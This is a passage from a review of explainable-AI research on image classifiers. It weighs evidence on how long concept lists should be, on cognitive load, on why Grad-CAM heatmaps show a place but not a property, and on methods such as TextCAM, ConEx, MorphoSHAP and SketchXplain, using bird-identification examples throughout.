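| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Example photos | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s | – |

People worked at nearly the same pace however long the list was, but they missed a larger share of the concepts in longer lists. Going from 8 to 16 concepts added 10.1 seconds, or about 1.3 seconds per extra concept, and going from 16 to 32 added 18.7 seconds, or about 1.2 per extra concept. These times fit a fixed eight seconds or so for the photo and the final answer, plus a little over a second for each concept. The last column, which divides the median time by the number of concepts, would therefore fall for longer lists even if people didn't rush, because the fixed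 time is spread over more concepts.

In the second part of the study, participants chose their preferred length of explanation. Bar charts showed how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's answers, so participants could see how much agreement they would lose by choosing a shorter one. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21%), 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% must have chosen 4.

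### How well the evidence supports a limit of 32

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. This is a sensible warning against lists of hundreds, but the results don't show that people's performance drops sharply at 32. Recognition fell by 10.7 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts and by only 4.2 between 16 and 32. No participants did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the study can't show whether performance collapses beyond 32.

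The fall in recognition is also hard to interpret. The concepts added to a longer list may include small or unfamiliar objects, such as a sconce, that people would miss on a short list too. Researchers could separate length from difficulty by comparing how often people recognise the same eight concepts on lists of different lengths. Recognition is also a percentage of the listed concepts that are in the photo, so someone who finds 57% of them with a long list may have found more objects than someone who finds 72% with a short one.

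Accuracy in predicting the model's answer hardly changed, apparently because the extra concepts made up for the ones people missed. However, for the concept groups, a program added up the scores of the concepts that participants marked and took the answer with the highest total. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether people had trouble weighing 32 pieces of evidence themselves. The groups were also small and their scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several points. For the same reason, the advantage of 8 concepts over example photos (64.8% to 60.0%) may be chance.

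Most participants wanted fewer than 32 concepts. Forty percent wanted 8 or fewer, and 73% wanted 16 or fewer. But as with the birdwatchers who liked prototypes, preferring a certain length doesn't show that people perform best with it.

The best argument for a short list in this study is that participants shown 8 concepts spent 29 seconds less on each photo than those shown 32, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This result doesn't extend to catching the model's mistakes, because participants never had to judge whether the model was right.

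### Why the number of items is not enough

Some items take much more effort than others. Lage and colleagues measured this by writing sets of if-then rules by hand and presenting them as a computer's reasons for recommending meals or medicines to aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens need, so they had to use the rules. The team recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and other checks.

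Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurred in several rules, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such a combination wherever it applied instead of defining it once under a new name. Repeating a familiar condition in more lines made no significant difference.

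None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Participants could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. In the scene study, longer lists also took more time to use but didn't reduce accuracy. Birdwatchers using an app in the field might stop reading instead of taking longer.

The aliens are very different from bird photos, but the result suggests that a designer should count unfamiliar terms separately. "White supercilium" is a new concept for a beginner, who may need longer to understand it than to check several entries such as "red crest". "White eyebrow" gives the same information and takes much less effort to understand.

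The size of each item matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that, for models that answer questions about a text, highlighted sentences were more useful than isolated words for predicting the model. With one type of explanation, highlighting three features instead of one brought no further benefit. For a bird photo, the equivalent might be to name a whole part, such as the head, instead of marking several small patches on it, though this would need its own test.

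### What a short explanation leaves out

A shorter explanation is easier to read but describes less of the model's calculation. For a list of weighted concepts, the loss is easy to estimate. With the concepts sorted from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring plus and minus signs, the share of the total weight in the first *n* is:

$$\text{coverage}(n)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}|w_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}|w_k|}$$

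*N* is the length of the full list. In the bedroom example, the first 8 of the 37 concepts account for 51% of the total weight, the first 16 for 73% and the first 32 for 97%. Removing the last five therefore loses only about 3% of the weight, while a list of 8 omits nearly half. For a single photo, the sum should include only the concepts present in it.

Researchers can also train a model to use fewer concepts, so that the short list is complete. This may reduce accuracy. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared such models on CUB, starting from 312 attributes. Some scored the attributes with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and others learned them from labelled bird photos. The names in the first column also include the mathematical method each model used to drop attributes. The second column is calculated from the percentage of attributes each model left unused.

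| Model | Attributes used per photo | Share that were correct | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ℓ0 | 51 | 15% | 83.2% |
| Labelled photos, ℓ0 | 49 | 34% | 80.0% |
| Labelled photos, Bernoulli | 11 | 54% | 77.5% |
| CLIP, ℓ1 | 8 | 18% | 68.8% |

The most accurate model used 51 attributes per photo, but according to the dataset's labels, the bird did not have most of them. The third model used about a fifth as many attributes and more than half of them were correct, but it was 5.7 points less accurate. The model with the shortest lists did poorly on both accuracy and the share of correct attributes. It used 8 attributes per photo and 18% of them were correct, so a typical list would describe one or two real features of the bird.

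Panousis and Marcos then showed 50 people the lists from various models, with 30 photos each, and asked whether they thought the model had identified the bird correctly. Average trust in a model rose with the share of correct attributes (a correlation of 0.94), while list length was a weaker predictor. Trust correlated even more strongly with Clarity, a score that combines correctness, brevity and accuracy. After adjusting for Clarity, they found no separate effect of length, but this is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because Clarity already includes it. Trust is also an incomplete goal, since models that identified species more accurately tended to receive slightly less of it.

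These results cast doubt on the common practice of treating brevity as a sign of quality. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists brevity among the most widely used stand-ins for interpretability, but adds that only tests with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) propose another way to shorten a list, by finding a minimal set of concepts that is enough to produce the label. They erase all the other concepts from the network's internal representation of the photo and check that the label stays the same. The set is minimal if erasing any of the remaining concepts would change the label. For some photos of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough, which would alert a developer that the model may be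 relying on the background. But several different sets can each be enough for the same photo, so a user who sees only one may mistake it for the whole reason.

The best length also depends on what the user wants to do. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tested this with charts that explained predictions of house prices. One version showed a bar for each factor, another showed a curve of how the price changed across each factor's whole range, and a third mixed a few curves with bars. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the study, only the 398 who passed a chart-reading test took part.

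Participants read the bars and the mixed version faster than the full set of curves, and redrew them more accurately from memory. But when they could look at the charts and had to work out how changing one factor would affect the price, they did best with the curves, second best with the mixed version and worst with the bars. The bars were easier to remember because they showed less, but they left out information needed for this question.

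A developer looking for faults in an image classifier is like the participants who had to answer "what if" questions. If the classifier relies on a harbour or on snow, a list that stops at eight concepts may leave that out, and the developer has time to spend a minute on each photo. A birdwatcher with one photo needs enough detail to decide whether to believe the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect developers to accept longer explanations that are more correct, although their study tested only people with little background in machine learning. Abdul and colleagues similarly distinguish between music listeners, who may be happy with a simple reason for a recommended song, and doctors, who may need more detail to decide on treatment.

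Cutting too much from an explanation has risks for lay users as well. *Incremental XAI* (2024) notes that removing features limits what an explanation can express and that oversimplified explanations erode trust. It instead builds up an explanation in increments, so that people can add to what they already understand.

### Measuring the load itself

Asking people how hard an explanation was to read may not reveal overload. In the house-price study, the three groups gave similar ratings of mental effort, averaging 5.8 out of 7, even though the full set of curves took longer to read. Each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

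Abdul and colleagues also tried to predict load from the charts. They counted each bar as one chunk and split each curve into chunks at its peaks and troughs, so a curve with two turning points had three chunks. In a separate study with 305 people, a formula combining these counts with participants' age and memory of the charts explained about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. The formula is accurate enough to compare drafts of a chart, but not to decide how much a particular user can take in. Nobody appears to have calibrated a similar count for heatmaps, where users have to judge areas and shades of colour.

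The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a widely used questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and frustration. Many researchers skip the step where each participant weights these aspects by importance. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) tested several versions online and found that the full version provided more insight without much extra burden. Eye tracking can add signs of effort that people don't report. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) summarises the usual measures, noting that pupils widen under higher load and that the eyes rest longer on things that are hard to process.

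Recent measurements don't show that more explanation always means more load. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 healthcare professionals ultrasound images of breast tissue and added detail in stages. The system first showed its diagnosis alone, then added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. Ratings of mental demand did not change significantly at any stage. Stress was significantly higher than with the diagnosis alone only at the stage that added the tumour's location. That was one of six comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of detail can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

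*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a paper on software that searches for good settings, reports that adding explanations lowered mental demand. For explanations in the form of rules, the average rating fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. Practice may explain some of the drop, if people did the task without explanations first. An explanation can save more effort than it requires when it replaces work the user would otherwise do.

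Load also depends on the answer being explained. Participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reported lower load and relied on the AI more when it was confident. Low load is not always a good sign, because people may find a task easy when they have stopped checking the answer.

Longer explanations can have a similar effect by being more persuasive. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles and then saw an AI's label with a brief or a detailed explanation. The odds of changing their decision were about three times as high with the detailed explanation, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 6.9. A designer who sees users agree with a model more often after adding detail should check whether they also agree more often with its wrong answers.

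### Setting a default amount

No study has established a single number of concepts, prototypes or highlighted regions that works for all users, but a designer can reach a reasonable default in five steps.

1. **Write down the decision the user has to make.** For a bird app, this might be whether to accept the species name. For a developer, it might be whether the model relies on the background.
2. **Remove what can't help with that decision.** Drop concepts that are absent from the photo unless their absence matters to the user, merge near-identical prototypes, and replace technical terms with familiar ones.
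3. **Find the shortest version that still represents the model.** Rank the remaining items by how much they contributed, then check on a large set of photos how many are needed before the shortened list gives the same answer as the model in, say, 95% of cases. This requires no participants.
4. **Test a few amounts on people.** Show separate groups the model's answer alone, the shortest version from step 3, and one or two longer ones, using the same photos. Record how many wrong answers they believe, how many right ones they reject, how long they take, and their NASA-TLX ratings.
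5. **Choose the smallest amount that the longer versions don't clearly beat.** If none of them does better than the answer alone, the problem is probably not the amount.

Suppose the shortest adequate list for the bird app has 6 concepts, and the team compares it with a list of 12. In this invented example, people believe 67% of wrong answers with no explanation, 57% with 6 concepts and 56% with 12, and they reject about the same number of right answers in each group. If the longer list takes twice as long to read, the 6-concept list is the better default. By the earlier calculation, each group needs about 365 verdicts on wrong answers, or roughly 1,100 across the three groups. The team would need more to tell 57% from 56%.

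Language models are a poor substitute for human participants in step 4. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that models standing in for users often gave the same predictions with and without the explanation, probably because they already knew enough to answer. If a model's predictions don't depend on the explanation, they can't show whether it is too long.

If the app serves both birdwatchers and developers, the team should repeat the steps for each group instead of averaging their results. The full list, ordered by importance, is a sensible starting point for developers. If one screen has to serve everyone, it can show the short version by default, with a control such as a slider to reveal the rest.

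## Finding out what a highlighted region means

People can't use a short explanation if they can't tell what it refers to. Heatmaps are especially prone to this problem because the calculation behind them discards information that users need.

### Why a heatmap shows a place and not a property

Imagine two classifiers that both correctly label a photo of a male cardinal. Leaves hide most of the bird, so only its head is visible. One classifier relies on the colour red, the other on the pointed shape of the crest. For simplicity, suppose that both have the same two channels, one that responds to red and one that responds to pointed outlines. In the colour classifier, Grad-CAM gives the red channel a weight of 0.5 and the outline channel a weight of 0. In the crest classifier, the weights are the other way round. With invented values for the channels, the heatmaps would be:

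| Part of the photo | Red channel | Outline channel | Heatmap of the colour classifier | Heatmap of the crest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps have a bright blob over the head and almost nothing elsewhere. A reader could use the weights to see how the classifiers differ, but Grad-CAM adds the weighted channels together, so the reader can't tell which channel a total of 3.0 came from.

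This difference affects how the classifiers handle other birds. The colour classifier may well label a summer tanager a cardinal, and it may miss a female cardinal, which is mostly brown but has the same crest. The crest classifier should get both right but could mistake another crested species for a cardinal. A birdwatcher can't predict any of this from the two heatmaps.

In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls, then trained two classifiers on features from the same network, one to recognise shape and the other colour. For a picture of a red ball, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM heatmaps were nearly identical, and both highlighted the ball.

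Low resolution adds to the problem. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces a photo of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells in its last convolutional layer. The heatmap therefore has only 49 values for about 50,000 pixels, and each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. If the cardinal's head is 64 pixels across, it covers about four cells, which contain the crest, mask, eye and bill. Each cell also draws on pixels outside its square, because every convolution combines neighbouring values. A high value over the bill may therefore come partly from the mask.

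A sharper map could separate the crest from the mask, just as pixel-level maps helped people with the leaves in the study by Colin and colleagues. But even a perfect outline of the crest would look the same for the colour classifier and the crest classifier.

### Which part it is, and what about it mattered

The term "semantic-pixel gap" refers to two difficulties that need different solutions. Users may not know which part of the bird the highlighted region covers, or they may recognise the part but not know whether its colour, shape, texture or size mattered.

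The name of a highlighted part depends on what the photo shows at that spot. A bird's crest is in the same place whichever classifier produced the heatmap, so a sharper map, a labelled diagram or a part name shown on hover can identify it. Anyone who knows birds can check the name.

Looking at a photo doesn't reveal which property of a highlighted part the classifier used. The cardinal's crest, for example, is both red and pointed, and the classifier could have used either property or both. The Merlin user who asked why the highlighted bird was important had this difficulty, as did the people who saw highlighted ears on both kinds of fox. Part names would not have helped them. A designer who hears that users "don't understand the heatmap" should therefore ask them to name the highlighted part. If they can, better part labels are unlikely to solve the problem.

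### What the heatmap is supposed to explain

Users may also misread a heatmap because they have a different question in mind from the one it was designed to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is whether the map explains an answer on its own or in contrast to an alternative. Granularity is whether the answer is a single class, such as "husky", or a broader group, such as "dog".

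| | By itself | In contrast to an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Single class** | Why a husky? | Why a husky and not a Shih-tzu? |
| **Group** | Why a dog? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a Shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Someone who sees highlighted fur and doesn't know which distinction the map explains could draw the wrong conclusion.

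A simple way to make a contrastive heatmap is to apply Grad-CAM to the difference between two scores, such as the cardinal score minus the summer tanager score. Each channel's weight is then its cardinal weight minus its tanager weight. Suppose a third classifier has one channel for red and one for pointed outlines. Red has a weight of 0.5 for both species, while pointed outlines have a weight of 0.4 for the cardinal and 0 for the tanager. In a photo of the whole bird, the head has a value of 6 in both channels, and the body has 6 for red and 0 for outlines. The ordinary cardinal map gives the head 5.4 and the body 3.0. In the contrastive map, red cancels out, leaving 2.4 for the head and 0 for the body. The second map is more useful to someone deciding between the two species, although it still doesn't show that the crest's outline was the reason.

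Elisha and colleagues also developed a separate faithfulness measure for each of four kinds of question. To test a map that contrasts two classes, they black out its highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, and track the difference between the model's probabilities for the two classes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best method, which combines information from several layers, scored 25.1, Grad-CAM adapted to this question scored 22.6, and the weakest method scored 13.5.

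Maps that contrasted a class with the rest of its group scored lower than maps about whole groups. Elisha and colleagues infer that groups are easier to explain than fine distinctions. This is plausible, but each measure uses a different formula, so the scores are not on a common scale. The measures also don't involve users, so they can't show how often people misunderstand what a map is about. A designer can easily reduce this risk by putting the question above the map, for example "Why a cardinal and not a summer tanager?"

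### Adding words, shapes or drawings

An earlier method, concept relevance propagation, keeps the channels separate. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a class and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the values that produced it. Concept relevance propagation can restrict this backward pass to one channel at a time. The user sees a heatmap for each important channel and example images in which that channel contributed strongly. For the colour classifier, these might be pictures of red birds, red flowers and red cars. As with prototypes, users have to work out what the examples have in common.

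Four newer methods try to do more of this work for the user while keeping the explanation static.

**TextCAM** gives each channel a meaning before adding the channels together. For every channel, it finds the 100 images in a reference set that activate the channel most and the 100 that activate it least. It converts all of them into lists of numbers with CLIP, which places images and texts with similar meanings close together. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, then finds the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two sets of images. For a new photo, TextCAM calculates:

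$$T=\sum_k \alpha_k\, a_k\, p_k$$

Here *p* is the direction for channel *k*, *a* is the channel's average value in the photo, and α is its Grad-CAM weight. This resembles the sum behind the heatmap, but it combines the directions that represent the channels' meanings instead of the channels' maps. The result should point towards "red" for the colour classifier and towards "pointed" for the crest classifier.

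TextCAM then selects a few words from a prepared vocabulary, five by default, whose CLIP directions together come closest to *T*. It penalises long selections and words with similar meanings. It can also divide the channels among the selected words and draw a heatmap for each. For a photo of an American egret, the words included "feathered", "long-necked" and "gangly", each with its own map. "Gangly" shows a limit of the format, because it describes a bird's whole build and has no obvious place on the photo.

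**ConEx** (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of attributes for each class, generated by the language model GPT-4o. The list for the green heron includes "long sharp beak" and "yellow legs". GroundedSAM, a program that outlines the area of an image matching a phrase, then searches for these attributes in photos of the class. ConEx keeps those that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, which left 348 attributes for the birds in CUB.

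To link an attribute to the classifier, ConEx feeds the network 100 outlined regions that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes. It subtracts the average features of the second set from those of the first, which gives a concept vector. For a new photo, it maps where the network's features match this vector and multiplies the result by a layer-wise relevance map. An area therefore lights up only if the attribute seems to be there and the area contributed to the answer. Finally, ConEx blacks out the attribute's region and measures the relative drop in the probability of the class:

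$$w_k=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus k)}{p(x)}$$

If blacking out the region for "red crest" reduces the probability of "cardinal" from 0.90 to 0.36, the attribute gets a weight of 0.6. The user can see a separate map for each attribute and a combined map that applies these weights.

ConEx makes these maps only for convolutional networks. Vision transformers, another common type of classifier, typically divide an image into patches 16 pixels wide and exchange information among all of them. A small part such as a beak may be split across several patches, and its features become mixed with those of the rest of the photo.

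**MorphoSHAP** (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) assigns scores to shapes instead of pixels or grid cells. It divides the photo into connected areas that are lighter or darker than their surroundings, which can be nested. Each shape gets one of eight size levels and a geometric label, such as "circle", "triangle", "elongated" or "complex". Either fixed rules or a small neural network can choose the label.

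The score is a Shapley value, which in game theory measures how much each member of a team contributes. Suppose a photo has only two shapes, a crest and a bill, and MorphoSHAP can hide either one by turning it grey. The model's score for "cardinal" is 1 with both hidden, 4 with only the crest visible, 2 with only the bill visible and 6 with both visible. Revealing the crest adds 3 when the bill is hidden and 4 when it is visible, so the crest's Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The bill's value is likewise 1.5. The two values add up to 5, the full rise from 1 to 6. Photos with many shapes have too many combinations to try, so MorphoSHAP estimates the values from a sample of 1,024 combinations. It displays them as a heatmap, a bar chart or a sentence, which might say that "a large complex structure" was the main support for the prediction.

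**SketchXplain** replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. The classifier is a concept bottleneck model, and for faces its concepts are muscle movements, such as raised cheeks. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for each movement. A separate network turns the photo into a detailed line drawing, and the heatmaps determine which lines to emphasise. Zhang and colleagues tested SketchXplain with brief displays of faces.

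SketchXplain samples 24 curved strokes from the emphasised lines and adjusts them 1,000 times, which takes about ten seconds per image. Each adjustment aims to reduce this quantity:

$$L=-\cos(s,\text{photo})-0.1\cos(s,\text{label})+0.01\,\kappa$$

The two cosines measure the CLIP similarity of the sketch *s* to the photo and to the name of the predicted expression. The last term, κ, is larger for strokes that bend sharply. The program does not use the name for the final 30% of the adjustments, so that finer details can emerge.

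### Whether the words match what the classifier used

In all four methods, the words or lines come from something other than the original classification, so they may describe what is visible in the photo instead of what the classifier used. "Red" and "pointed" both describe a cardinal's crest accurately, so either word would sound convincing for either of the two cardinal classifiers. A good test therefore needs visible properties that the classifier is known not to use.

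Zhao and colleagues ran such a test with their cubes and balls. TextCAM chose among the words red, blue, yellow, cube, ball and cylinder. For 100 new images per classifier, some with yellow cylinders added as a distraction, its top word was always the correct shape for the shape classifier and the correct colour for the colour classifier. A method that only described the picture would have chosen the same word for both classifiers.

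This is the strongest evidence for any of the four methods, but it may not apply to bird photos. The test pictures contained equal numbers of each combination of colour and shape, whereas in bird photos, properties tend to occur together. If most of the photos that activate the pointed-outline channel show male cardinals, they also contain a lot of red. The direction that separates them from other photos would then be partly a direction for "red", and TextCAM could wrongly indicate that the crest classifier relies on colour. A vocabulary for birds also has far more than six words, including many near-synonyms.

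Two further experiments are less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on different image styles and found that TextCAM's words for sketches mostly described shape, while its words for clip art referred to colour more often. But sketches contain little colour, so a method that only described the images would probably have produced a similar pattern.

In the other experiment, they trained a shape classifier on pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. When they switched off 175 of the network's 2,048 channels, chosen because they carried information about colour, accuracy on colour-balanced pictures rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, so the classifier had evidently been using colour as a shortcut. But they found these channels with a separate program trained on colour labels, not with TextCAM's words. Once the channels were off, TextCAM's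 descriptions referred more to shape and less to colour, while the heatmaps stayed much the same. This suggests that a developer could use the words to notice such a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that the words are enough to fix it.

The ConEx team relied mainly on tests that hide parts of the image. One was a deletion test like the one Colin and colleagues used to measure faithfulness. For ResNet-50 on CUB, ConEx scored 8.2 and Grad-CAM 12.6, where lower is better. ConEx also did better on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails, scoring 0.64 for correctness compared with 0.56 for Grad-CAM. On this scale, 0.5 means no relationship, so the scores correspond to average rank correlations of only 0.28 and 0.12 between the importance assigned to a part and the effect of removing it.

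These results concern which parts mattered. Blacking out a crest removes both its colour and its shape, so "red crest" and "pointed crest" would get about the same weight from either cardinal classifier. The concept vectors would probably not separate them either, because both attributes would come from many of the same outlined regions. A further test checks whether shifting the network's features along a concept vector would raise the class score, which comes closer to showing which attribute the classifier used. ConEx did better on this test than three other concept-based methods. But if the vector for "red crest" also encodes the crest's shape, a good result would not show whether the classifier used colour or shape.

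MorphoSHAP's scores come from the classifier itself, but turning a shape grey removes everything about it at once. If the crest comes out as a "small triangle" with a value of 3.5, that value could be due entirely to its colour. The label describes the area's shape and doesn't imply that the classifier responded to a triangle. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for classifiers that rely on fine texture, but they don't raise the more general problem that a shape label can be correct and still misleading.

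MorphoSHAP's faithfulness results don't measure whether people can tell what a highlighted region means. On ImageNet, when the highest-ranked areas were hidden first, MorphoSHAP scored 0.126 and Grad-CAM scored 0.253, where lower is better. But the test hid whole shapes for MorphoSHAP and pixels or other kinds of regions for the other methods, so it is hard to attribute the difference to better explanations alone.

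The geometric labels are not always correct either. In 493 photos of traffic signs, MorphoSHAP found and correctly named the sign's shape 74% of the time with the neural network and 57% with fixed rules. Traffic signs are an easy case because they have standard shapes. Many parts of a bird would presumably be labelled "complex", and a birdwatcher would learn very little from that label.

SketchXplain has one advantage here, because the predicted muscle movements are a step in the classifier's calculation. The drawing is further removed from that calculation, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a rationalisation that goes beyond the scope of the original model. They used CLIP to check the sketch's similarity to the label, the concepts and the photo. CLIP had also guided the strokes, so a good score was to be expected. A second model for comparing sketches, photos and text gave consistent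 results, but neither check can show whether the classifier used the lines in the drawing.

SketchXplain's drawing method could also hide the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier calls a sad face happy, the formula rewards strokes that make the sketch look happier. The effect may be small, since the label has a tenth of the photo's weight and drops out towards the end. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether users could spot the classifier's errors, so nobody knows whether the sketches make wrong labels more believable.

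### What people could do with these explanations

Zhao and colleagues write that TextCAM improves human understanding, but unlike the other three teams, they did not test their method on people.

| Method | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 58 | Match a highlighted concept to one of five sets of examples | 72.1% correct, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% for two other concept-based methods |
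| MorphoSHAP | 43 | Identify an object when only the highlighted area is visible | 89.7% correct, compared with 91.7% for Grad-CAM |
| SketchXplain | 176 | Name the expression in a picture shown for a fraction of a second | Better than a heatmap without the photo |

In the ConEx study, people recognised ConEx's concepts more consistently than those of ACE and MCD, two other methods that find concepts automatically. The study didn't test plain heatmaps, so we can't tell whether ConEx improves on them. The five options came from the same class, which made the task harder than telling a bird from a car, but participants could choose up to three of them. They were also matching pictures to pictures, so they could succeed without knowing what the classifier had used.

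In a second part of the study, participants rated how well the concept lists for ten ImageNet classes matched their classes, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10. This mainly confirms that GPT-4o can describe common objects, because a list could fit cardinals perfectly even if the classifier looked only at the branch.

Participants in the MorphoSHAP study saw the highlighted areas but not the geometric labels that distinguish the method. All methods revealed the same amount of the image. The two-point difference from Grad-CAM could be due to chance, as could the differences in how long people took. MorphoSHAP did clearly better than one of the two other region-based methods, scoring 89.7% against 81.6%. When participants saw the heatmaps side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the best in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. As with the Merlin users and prototypes, a strong preference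 did not come with better performance.

Whether people can guess the object is also a questionable measure of an explanation. If a classifier recognises ships by the harbour, a faithful explanation would reveal only the harbour, and people might fail to guess "ship". An explanation that revealed the ship would score better despite being less faithful.

In the SketchXplain study, participants who saw an image for 33 milliseconds, the shortest duration, gave answers that matched the classifier's label significantly more often with sketches than with photos. They weren't asked to predict the classifier's label for the original face. At longer durations, the photos did as well as the sketches, but people recalled more of the relevant muscle movements from the sketches than from heatmaps or other drawings. The sketches therefore communicate an expression quickly, which is what the formula rewards.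 A plain outline of the face also beat the photo at 33 milliseconds, so part of the benefit probably comes from simplification and not from anything specific to the classifier.

Interviews about skin lesions give a better idea of how drawings might help people judge the properties of a highlighted region. Zhang and colleagues asked ten people without clinical training to look for warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border or uneven colour, with different explanations drawn over the photo. One participant found the heatmap too blurred to show the true border. Another display, which used the heatmap to mask less important parts of the photo, made the lesion's colour look uneven when it was not. The broken lines in a sketch helped one person confirm that a border was irregular, but another found the sketch more complex than a plain outline and slower to understand. These observations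 are useful to designers, but with so few participants they are not evidence that sketches improve diagnosis.

Researchers could test this more directly with the two cardinal classifiers. They could train one to rely on colour and the other on the crest, confirm this with new images, and explain the classifiers' answers to two groups of people. One group would see only heatmaps, and the other would also see the words or drawings. Both groups would then predict how each classifier would label a summer tanager, a female cardinal and a crested bird of another species. If the two classifiers' heatmaps look alike, the heatmap-only group should do little better than chance at predicting which classifier will make which mistake. Accurate words should help the other group, while plausible but wrong ones, such as "red" for the crest classifier, would lead to wrong predictions.

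## Checking that a concept or prototype means what it seems to mean

Unlike heatmaps, which only mark a place in the photo, concept lists and prototype matches offer a meaning, as a name or a second picture. That meaning may not fit the photo or the classifier. A user who reads "red crest +2.1" next to a photo of a cardinal will assume that the program found a red crest and that the classifier relied on it. But the program may have responded to red feathers anywhere on the bird, or the classifier may have ignored the crest. The explanation looks the same in every case, so developers need to check for these mistakes before showing it to anyone.

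### The same classifier with different probe images

Most classifiers learn only labels such as "cardinal", so a program that explains them with named concepts usually takes the names from a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labelled with concepts. The program runs the classifier on these images and looks for concepts that tend to occur with a certain answer or with strong activity in a certain neuron (a single unit of the network).

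The classifier doesn't change during this process, so its explanation shouldn't depend much on which probe images the developer picks. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k, a set of 19,733 labelled images, and once with Pascal, a set of 10,103. Both are part of the Broden dataset. For each scene, they fitted a weighted list of concepts that imitated the network's answers. These were the top concepts for three scenes:

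| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Dogs more likely appear in the Pascal list for corn fields because of the dataset than because of the network. They are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so the fitting procedure had many more chances to find a coincidence involving dogs. A person shown only the Pascal list might conclude that the network recognises corn fields partly by dogs.

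Ramaswamy and colleagues then labelled 123 of the network's neurons with NetDissect, which names each neuron after the concept whose outlined areas best overlap with the areas where the neuron is active. The two probe datasets led to very different names for 60 of them. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, but most of these did not count as responding to both concepts, because the score for the name from the other dataset was usually below NetDissect's threshold of 0.04. Some of the winning names barely passed this threshold. One neuron's best match was "tent" in ADE20k, with a score of 0.042, and "bus" in Pascal, with a score of 0.279. A name can therefore be the best of several poor matches, so a developer should look at the score before using it.

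The third method, TCAV, represents each concept as a vector in the network's feature space that separates images with the concept from images without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed these vectors for 32 concepts, once with each dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For "rock" it was −0.02, even though each vector detected rocks well in its own dataset.

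This result is less clear than the neuron names, because two vectors can point in different directions and still pick out the same images. If rocks usually have a rough texture and grey colour, one vector can rely on the texture and the other on the colour. A more direct test is to apply the Pascal vector for "rock" to ADE20k photos and count how many rocks it finds. Computing two vectors from separate halves of one dataset would also show how much they differ when the images come from the same source.

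For any of these methods, a developer can repeat the explanation with a second probe dataset, or with random halves of the first, and keep only the names that appear each time. Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend probe images that resemble the classifier's training images, though they acknowledge that this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels. A classifier trained on CUB is an easy case because CUB has labelled attributes, but birdwatchers' phone photos may look quite different.

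*ProDG* avoids probe images by having an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate one channel of the classifier. The search starts from prompts based on the class names. The method depends on the generator, so it may fail for concepts that the generator never learned to depict.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

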